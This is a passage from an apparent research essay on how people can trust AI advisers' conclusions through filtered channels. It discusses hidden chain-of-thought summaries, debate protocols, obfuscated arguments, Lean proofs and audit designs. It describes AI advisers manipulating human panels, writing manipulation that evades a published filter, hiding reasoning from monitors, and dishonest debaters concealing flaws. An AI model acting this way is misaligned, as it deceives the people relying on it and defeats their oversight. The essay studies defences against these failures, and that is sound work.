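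But a judge could also use this power to exclude the file, which would leave the jurors with the gossip and 70 per cent accuracy. The argument therefore justifies the power only when the judge knows which evidence is better and wants the right verdict, and courts don't simply assume that every judge is like that.

| Limit on a judge | How it works in court | Would the panel's channel have it? |
|---|---|---|
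| Public rules | Anyone can read the grounds for exclusion | Yes for a printed list of answers, but a trained filter's real standard may not be written down anywhere |
| Opposing parties | Lawyers for both sides know about the disputed evidence and argue over it | Only if the organisers let both sides see the unfiltered text |
| Appeal | Lawyers put the excluded evidence on record, and a higher court can overturn the verdict | Only if someone keeps the original text and an independent body may read it |
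| An end point | Jurors can read whatever they like after the verdict | Yes for a single vote, but a personal filter could run for life |

The panel's organisers could adopt all of these. They could also copy the word "substantially" from the federal rule, so that evidence is admitted in doubtful cases.

An appeal against the organisers' decision to withhold an argument would be harder to arrange than an appeal in court. Lawyers and appeal judges can safely read about a defendant's old conviction, but if the adviser's argument is persuasive enough to mislead 20 citizens, it might also mislead the people reviewing the decision. The more dangerous the argument is, the fewer people can safely check that it was right to hide it. An organiser could also hide a good argument by claiming that it is too dangerous to show to a reviewer.

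Jurors also know that they are missing something. *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001) describes the exclusions as a way to "blindfold" jurors to facts that might improperly influence them. But jurors can still guess what was left out, just as Ought's judges supplied a reason that was missing from an argument. If the panel receives a "yes" without the reasons, its members will probably imagine some, and the organisers can't control which ones.

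### AI companies that summarise a model's reasoning

AI companies already act as channel designers when they decide how much to show of the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic displayed this reasoning in raw form when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) said this would help people understand and check the answers. It also warned that attackers might use the reasoning to get around the model's safeguards, and that a model might start to hide some of its thoughts if it learned in training that they would be displayed. The company said it would reconsider whether to show the reasoning of later models.

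Anthropic no longer offers any setting that returns a model's raw reasoning, according to *Thinking*, its page for software developers. A different model writes a summary of the reasoning, and the newest models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for the summary. The page gives "preventing misuse" as the reason. Some models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in an answer. Anthropic warns that its safety systems sometimes cut short the reasoning displayed in the consumer app.

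OpenAI likewise doesn't return the text of a model's reasoning to developers, although they can request a summary. When it released its o1 models, the company explained this policy by citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. It also said that it did not want to show users an "unaligned" chain of thought. Willison, a software developer who quotes the statement in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on the reasoning, and was not at all happy with the decision. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* reports that a representative later gave another reason, that the raw reasoning is hard to understand.

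Google also returns only summaries of its Gemini models' reasoning, though it charges for the full reasoning. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports an outcry among developers when Google removed the full text. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager, replied that the change was "purely cosmetic" and that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app.

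Not every company hides its models' reasoning. eWeek noted that DeepSeek's R1 showed its reasoning in full, and anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose files are public, can read everything it writes. OpenAI has also released open-weight models, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers not to show the raw reasoning to end users, though that reasoning may help researchers. *What is reasoning*, written by a programmer, laments that companies hide reasoning but acknowledges that it can be long and confusing, which is probably a good reason to keep it separate from the answer.

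A summary of a model's reasoning leaves out most of it. OpenAI says a model may produce tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. At 3.7 bits each, 20,000 tokens carry about 74,000 bits, while a 200-word summary carries about 900. Whoever trains the summarising model decides which 1 per cent to keep. The raw reasoning is often incomplete too, but a reader of the summary can't tell whether the model or the summariser left something out.

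These companies show that a designer can have several motives for hiding reasoning at once. Preventing misuse protects the public, a tidy display suits users, and keeping the reasoning from competitors protects the company. All three motives lead to the same summary, so a user who finds something missing cannot tell which one explains it. None of the companies says that it hides reasoning to protect users from manipulation, so the case does not test the narrow channels that safety researchers have proposed.

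The monitoring argument for hiding raw reasoning deserves more weight than the commercial one. A company that displayed the raw reasoning would be tempted to train the model to make it look good, which would make it less useful for catching bad behaviour. This justifies limiting the audience, but not to the company alone. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) argues that showing users a "sanitized summary" is a decision about whether the people who depend on these systems, and outside auditors, should be able to interpret them. An auditor with access to the raw reasoning could check whether the summaries were fair.

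Users could also try to design the channel themselves. Taylor and Krishna (2026), in *Context-maxxing*, recommend open-source software that people run themselves, so that they control what information an AI model receives and what happens to it. They think this could give people more control over their own thinking than AI companies' standard apps do, but present the claim as something for researchers to test. Taylor and Krishna used such software to help write their paper, with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among others. But those companies still decide how much of their models' reasoning to show, even when users control what information the models receive.

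### When is one designer safer than many senders?

Without a designer, the panel is open to anybody who wants to persuade it. Suppose an open channel would mislead it on 30 per cent of its decisions. An honest designer would reduce that to 10 per cent rather than zero, because even a good filter misses some manipulation and deletes some honest arguments. A biased designer would raise it to 90 per cent. The panel is better off with a designer as long as the chance that the designer is biased is below 25 per cent. That threshold rises as senders get better at persuasion. If AI systems could mislead the panel half the time through an open channel, and the other figures stayed the same, it would be 50 per cent.

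The calculation changes when many people use the same designer. Suppose a thousand panels do, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the designer is biased. On average 180 panels will be misled, compared with 300 on an open channel. But there is a 10 per cent chance that about 900 will be misled in the same direction, with few others left to correct them. On the open channel, different senders mislead panels in different directions, and the 700 panels that got it right can argue with the rest. A society might reasonably accept more mistakes to avoid that risk, or insist that panels choose among several designers. Choosing among designers would help little if they all used the same underlying model, or if the filter came from the company that built the adviser.

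The panel can also reduce the chance of bias. It can ask whether the organisers would profit from cheap power. It can insist that they fix the questions, the permitted answers and the date of the vote before anyone knows what the adviser will say, so that they can't repeat the vote until the answer is "yes". It can let opponents of the policy help write the list of sentences. It can also require the organisers to publish the full argument after the vote, which gives them much less freedom to misrepresent it beforehand.

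On those terms, trusting a designer is probably safer than leaving the channel open for a single vote in which a very persuasive system has a stake. The case for a personal filter that screens someone's moral reading for decades is far weaker. Publishing the original text afterwards doesn't help if the filtering never ends, and the people who would have to notice that the filter defined manipulation wrongly would have learned what manipulation is from the text it let through.

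## Can people check a conclusion through a narrow channel without being given all the reasons?

A panel that trusts neither its adviser nor the organisers can still safely accept some conclusions by verifying them, without deferring to anyone or evaluating all the reasons. For example, anyone told that 89 is a factor of 8,633 can check by division that 8,633 is not prime. How far verification can replace trust depends on which conclusions can be tested this way.

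### Being convinced without learning why

A zero-knowledge proof takes this idea to its limit. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe zero knowledge as the requirement that an exchange reveal nothing beyond the validity of the claim. Suppose a laboratory claims that the water in two wells near the waste site is different, but won't say what the difference is or how it can tell. The water looks and tastes the same to the panel. A member could test the claim like this:

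1. She tosses a coin in private and fills an unmarked bottle from the east well if it lands heads, or from the west well if it lands tails.
2. She hands the bottle to the laboratory, which says which well the water came from.
3. She compares the answer with the coin, then starts again with a new toss.

If the water in the two wells were the same, the laboratory could only guess, and it would be right half the time. Its chance of guessing right in all n rounds would be (1/2)ⁿ, or about 3 per cent for five rounds, one in a thousand for ten and one in a million for twenty.

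The member ends up almost certain that the water differs but has no idea how. If the claim is true, the laboratory's replies are only the answers she already knew, so she could have written out the whole list of tosses and matching answers at home. For the same reason, the list would not convince anyone who wasn't there. Other people would have to trust that she tossed the coin fairly and didn't tell the laboratory the result, so a panel that verified a claim this way would still be asking the public to take its word.

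The test works quickly because a false claim would fail it half the time. Many other false claims would rarely fail a random check, so checking them this way saves no work. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule breaks only one of 200 requirements, a random check finds the problem one time in 200. The organiser would need about 600 random checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it, but she could check the whole list in 200.

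People also make mistakes when they check. If a false claim would pass a properly executed check with probability at most q, and the person executes the check properly with probability at least c, Zhang and colleagues put the real chance of a false claim passing at no more than

1 − c(1 − q).

If a member makes a mistake in one round out of ten, her chance of being fooled in each round of the wells example rises from 0.5 to 0.55. She then needs 12 rounds instead of 10 to bring her overall chance of being fooled below one in a thousand. Mistakes affect true claims more, because a single failed check leads to rejection. If every mistake made a true claim fail, it would pass all 12 rounds only 28 per cent of the time. With one mistake in a hundred rounds, she would need 11 rounds, and a true claim would pass them all about 90 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues have so far tried their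 method only with language models in both roles. The answers that passed without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics now offers a large example of conclusions that people can verify but not follow. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model was given roughly 4,000 problems and that the resulting manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

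When Lean accepts a proof, it guarantees that the formal statement follows from its axioms by its rules. A fairly small part of the program, called the kernel, checks the proof. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how long it is or how convincing it sounds. A reader can therefore ignore the proof and look only at the statement and the one-bit result.

She still has to trust the kernel, though she can also run the proof through other checkers written by independent programmers. She also has to make sure that the proof doesn't rely on an extra axiom. It is harder to confirm that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. In Lean's ordinary arithmetic for whole numbers from zero up, 3 − 5 equals 0, and so does any number divided by zero. A statement that ignores these conventions can look like a famous conjecture but be much easier to prove. In advanced mathematics, a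 three-line statement may depend on thousands of lines of definitions, so only an expert can tell whether it is the right one.

The remaining 58 per cent of the main results have no such guarantee, and OpenAI warned that they might contain problems. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Asking another AI system for its opinion is a poor substitute for one. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that ChatGPT called one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination, but a reader who accepts that verdict is only trusting a different source.

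Some mathematicians objected more to the lack of understanding than to the risk of error. One tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told Information Age's contributor that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, shared a statement from a group whose name translates as the Association for Human Mathematics. The statement called the release a show of power rather than scholarship and urged a return to science centred on human understanding. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields Medal winners had already warned in an open letter that the race to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics.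 Others were impressed, including Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that a person who had produced the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would win a Fields Medal at once.

OpenAI published the arguments in full and has promised to pay for workshops on understanding the main ones. But a mathematician who knows only that Lean accepted a theorem is in much the same position as a panel that has heard a reliable "yes". She can use the theorem, but she can't explain why it is true or tell whether the idea behind the proof would solve a similar problem.

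### Debate as a search for one small point

Most of the panel's questions can't be written in Lean, but an opposing AI system might be able to find the one point that a person needs to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true, useful information. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

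Suppose the adviser adds up 1,024 items and says that the clean-up will cost £900 million. An opponent says that the total is too low. The adviser has to state a subtotal for each half of the list, and the opponent says which half is wrong. They repeat this with the disputed half until, after ten rounds, one item is left and a member of the panel looks up its price. She finds the wrong item after reading twenty subtotals and checking one price. Random checks would almost certainly have missed a single false item out of 1,024, but an opponent who knows where it is can lead her to it. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

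In theory, this lets a judge with modest abilities settle extremely hard questions. Let H be the procedure the judge uses to decide whether the first debater has made its case on a question q. The first debater can always win if

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1,

which means that there is an opening statement x₁ such that, for every reply x₂, there is an answer x₃, and so on, that satisfies the judge. A judge who works alone, checking a solution that someone hands her, can handle the class of problems called NP, which includes finding the factors of a number. With perfect debaters she can handle PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never slips.

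They also expected short statements to protect the judge. They thought that one short sentence was unlikely to manipulate a person into doing something dangerous, and that a system that needed many sentences would give its opponent time to point out the manipulation.

Christiano had tried a game of this kind with pictures. Two debaters see an image and the judge doesn't. One debater might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then support that with simpler and simpler claims until the two disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. Irving and colleagues built a website for a similar game about cats and dogs. In their example, the honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and the liar replies that it is a blade of grass. The honest debater points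 out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the argument continues until one pixel can settle it. A pixel in 16 shades of grey carries four bits, but the judge also reads everything the debaters write, so only the part she can verify is narrow. People played the game informally, and Irving and colleagues left a proper experiment for later.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a debate experiment with programs in place of people. The judge was trained to recognise handwritten digits from four or six random pixels of the writing. An honest debater and a liar, who could both see the whole digit, then took turns choosing which pixels to show the judge.

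| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins when the liar may change its claim | Honest debater wins when the liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is not directly comparable with the judge's accuracy. In the last column the judge chooses between two digits instead of ten, but the liar won if any of the nine false digits could beat the true one. Making the liar commit to a digit in advance helped the honest debater much more than two extra pixels did.

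Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels that contained writing, so an honest debater arguing for a 5 could not show the blank space where an 8 would have a stroke. Ought's rebutters had the same difficulty when they needed to show that something was missing from a film review but could only quote from it. Irving and colleagues' experiment is now eight years old, and debates with human judges have since had mixed results.

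### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate exposes the false item in the clean-up bill only if the opponent knows where it is. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. They called these obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by saying that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of those statements must be false, but the honest debater can't say which, and she faces the same problem if the liar splits either range again. If the honest debater picks a range at random each time, she will almost always end up challenging a true statement.

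Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. But they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and these looked much like honest ones. To build one, they supported the false answer with subclaims that would each probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. After ten such subclaims, a liar would on average have about five reasonable-sounding false statements to build on.

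The honest side can't ask the judge to distrust long arguments, because its own may be just as long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out about 30 steps of one honest argument about physics, and that was less than half of them. To reach the right verdict, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a single step.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument through random checks only if it is small enough for those checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only when it has many flaws. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is bad, 50 random checks have about a 5 per cent chance of finding it. If the conclusion could be false only when 100 steps were bad, the same 50 checks would find at least one of them more than 99 per cent of the time. They believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither small nor robust enough.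 An engineer who has inspected thousands of corroded containers may be right to be 90 per cent confident that a new one will last, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

### Letting the opponent be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. In the last round, a human judges one small claim. Alice gets an initial reward for agreeing with Bob's first estimate of the answer. After that, she earns points only by correctly predicting the direction of his errors.

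Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does this again in the next round, he is off by at most one point. So she gains very little by hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

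The guarantee depends on the argument being stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Alice might say that 66 of 99 studies show that the waste containers will last a century. If most of the studies did not show this, she would have to be wrong about at least 17 of her 66, and ten random checks would catch an error about 95 per cent of the time. But if she claims only 50 of the 99, being wrong about one study would lose her the majority, and ten checks would catch that error only 18 per cent of the time. The rules reject delicate arguments like this second one even when they are correct. Mathematical proofs are about as delicate as arguments can be, since one bad step invalidates them, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to Lean and using debate for the rest.

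An honest Alice also has to know the answers to her own subclaims, so the method excludes knowledge she can't break into parts. The protection against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, but not necessarily for the one the panel cares about. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to train him, because the proof's procedure for constructing him needs the correct answers at every step. The upper limit on his size contains the factor 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is ten. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

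*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits. Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks one of her subclaims at random, with probabilities that give him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one if she is lying. After d levels, the chance that he has picked a false subclaim every time is at least 1/ρᵈ. In the example of the 66 studies, ρ is about four. With three such levels, one debate would catch a lie at least one time in 64, and about 300 debates would catch it 99 per cent of the time, whereas a full search would cover 99³, or nearly a million, subclaims. This guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

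Li and colleagues also proved that no set of rules can do substantially better on the same problems if it treats human judgment as a black box that returns answers without revealing how it reached them. Protocols that do substantially better will therefore have to assume something about how people judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions another assumption, made in most of the theory, that AI systems are ahead of people because they can compute more. They may be ahead mainly because they have learned facts about the world that people haven't. An opponent can point to the disputed item in a bill, but if only the AI systems have learned its price, the member has nowhere to look it up.

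### Giving back some of the reasons

When no complete test exists, the organisers can still let the panel see some of the adviser's reasons. They could ask the adviser to set out its 400 words as a claim tree of 20 pieces and let each member open any three, which would come to about 60 words, or roughly 270 bits. A member who suspects that the "yes" depends on discounting later harms could open that branch and evaluate it herself. If all 20 members chose at random, the chance that nobody opened a given piece would be only about 4 per cent. In practice they would open the pieces that interested them, and the adviser could make one branch look suspicious to keep them away from another. Zhang and colleagues deal with a similar problem by mixing a person's own questions with randomly chosen ones. The adviser would also have to fix the whole tree before anyone opened it, for the same reason that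 the liar in the digit experiment had to name its digit. Members would still have to trust the adviser not to leave a premise out of the tree.

Publishing the channel's rules lets people judge the organisers without reading anything the adviser wrote. If the filter is a trained program with no written rules, the organisers could let members run their own texts through it. A member might write 100 pairs of short arguments that differ only in which side they support. If the filter removed 30 of the arguments for closing the waste site and 10 of those for keeping it open, she would have good evidence of bias. But an adviser that can study the same filter can learn to write manipulation that gets past it. The panel also has to trust that the organisers use the filter they published.

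A panel could instead receive the output of several channels built by people who do not work together. Suppose each of three filters wrongly removes 10 per cent of honest arguments and lets through 10 per cent of manipulative ones, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| The panel reads a passage if | Honest passages lost | Manipulative passages that get through |
|---|---|---|
| one particular filter allows it | 10% | 10% |
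| any of the three allows it | 0.1% | 27% |
| at least two of the three allow it | 2.8% | 2.8% |

If the panel reads everything that at least one filter allows, it recovers nearly all the honest reasons but almost triples its exposure. If it reads only what a majority of the filters allow, it gets more of the honest reasons and less exposure than with a single filter. But the panel would have to trust that the filters are independent, as it would with a second adviser.

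The most complete way to restore evaluation is to let a few people read everything. Four of the 20 members, drawn by lot, could have full access for three months, tell the others only whether the filtered version is fair, and then hand over to another four. The other 16 would still be deferring, but to fellow members they know rather than to the organisers. The four auditors would have no protection from the unfiltered material, and within 15 months all 20 members would have had their turn. A vote among the auditors would not help much because, like Christiano's copies, they would all have read the same argument. The panel could compare the auditors' opinions before and after their term with everybody else's, and investigate any sudden shift. But the auditors might have changed their minds because they had finally seen a good reason, and nobody who had not read the same material could tell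 whether that was why.

Of these four designs, the claim tree seems to give the panel the most understanding for the least exposure. The other three mostly help people decide whom to trust.

### Why a moral conclusion is hard to test

The test of the wells works because everyone agrees what a wrong answer is, and because a false claim would produce a wrong answer half the time. Nobody can give such a figure for the claim that it is permissible to burden future generations, for the same reason that nobody can grade the adviser's past moral answers. Zhang and colleagues exclude statements without a definite truth value from their model. Some philosophers think moral claims have definite truth values, but even if they are right, the panel has no agreed way to find out which claims are true.

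Debate has a problem at its last step. Two systems could narrow the argument about the energy policy until they disagreed only about whether it matters that people who don't yet exist cannot be asked. That question is short enough for a judge to read safely, but she can't check the answer as she could check a pixel in an image. She can only report what she thinks. The theory of debate assumes that her answers to such small questions are correct. Two judges with different views about consent could therefore judge the same debate under the same rules and reach opposite results, and the theorem would apply equally to both.

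Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could trust debate for questions about cats and dogs but doubt it for complex moral questions. They wondered whether people who start with wrong moral sentiments could be talked out of them, and suggested measuring whether extra rounds of debate reduce known biases. Barnes and Christiano noted that when nobody knows the true answer, any reward system is likely to favour whatever sounds plausible to the people supervising it.

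The requirement of stability could also favour one kind of moral reasoning. Suppose one argument for a policy is that two-thirds of 99 relevant considerations support it. If that claim were false, a random check would reveal the error about one time in four. Another argument is that the policy is permissible because it breaks none of ten rules, such as a rule against imposing serious risks on people who have not agreed to them. A mistake about one rule would overturn that conclusion, and a random check would find it only one time in ten. If the organisers reject any argument whose errors would be caught less than one time in five, they will admit the weighing argument and reject the one based on rules, even if both are sound. Their choice of threshold, which looks technical, would then favour one side of an old dispute in ethics.

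People can use a narrow channel to check the parts of a moral argument that can be tested. The adviser might send the panel this argument: later generations will be richer; it is permissible to pass costs on to richer people, even without their consent; so the policy is permissible. Economists could debate the first premise, and a program like Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows. Each panel member would have to evaluate the second premise, which is about 75 bits long. But the adviser would have chosen which argument to send. To get the panel to vote against the policy, it could instead have sent an equally valid argument that began with the importance of consent.
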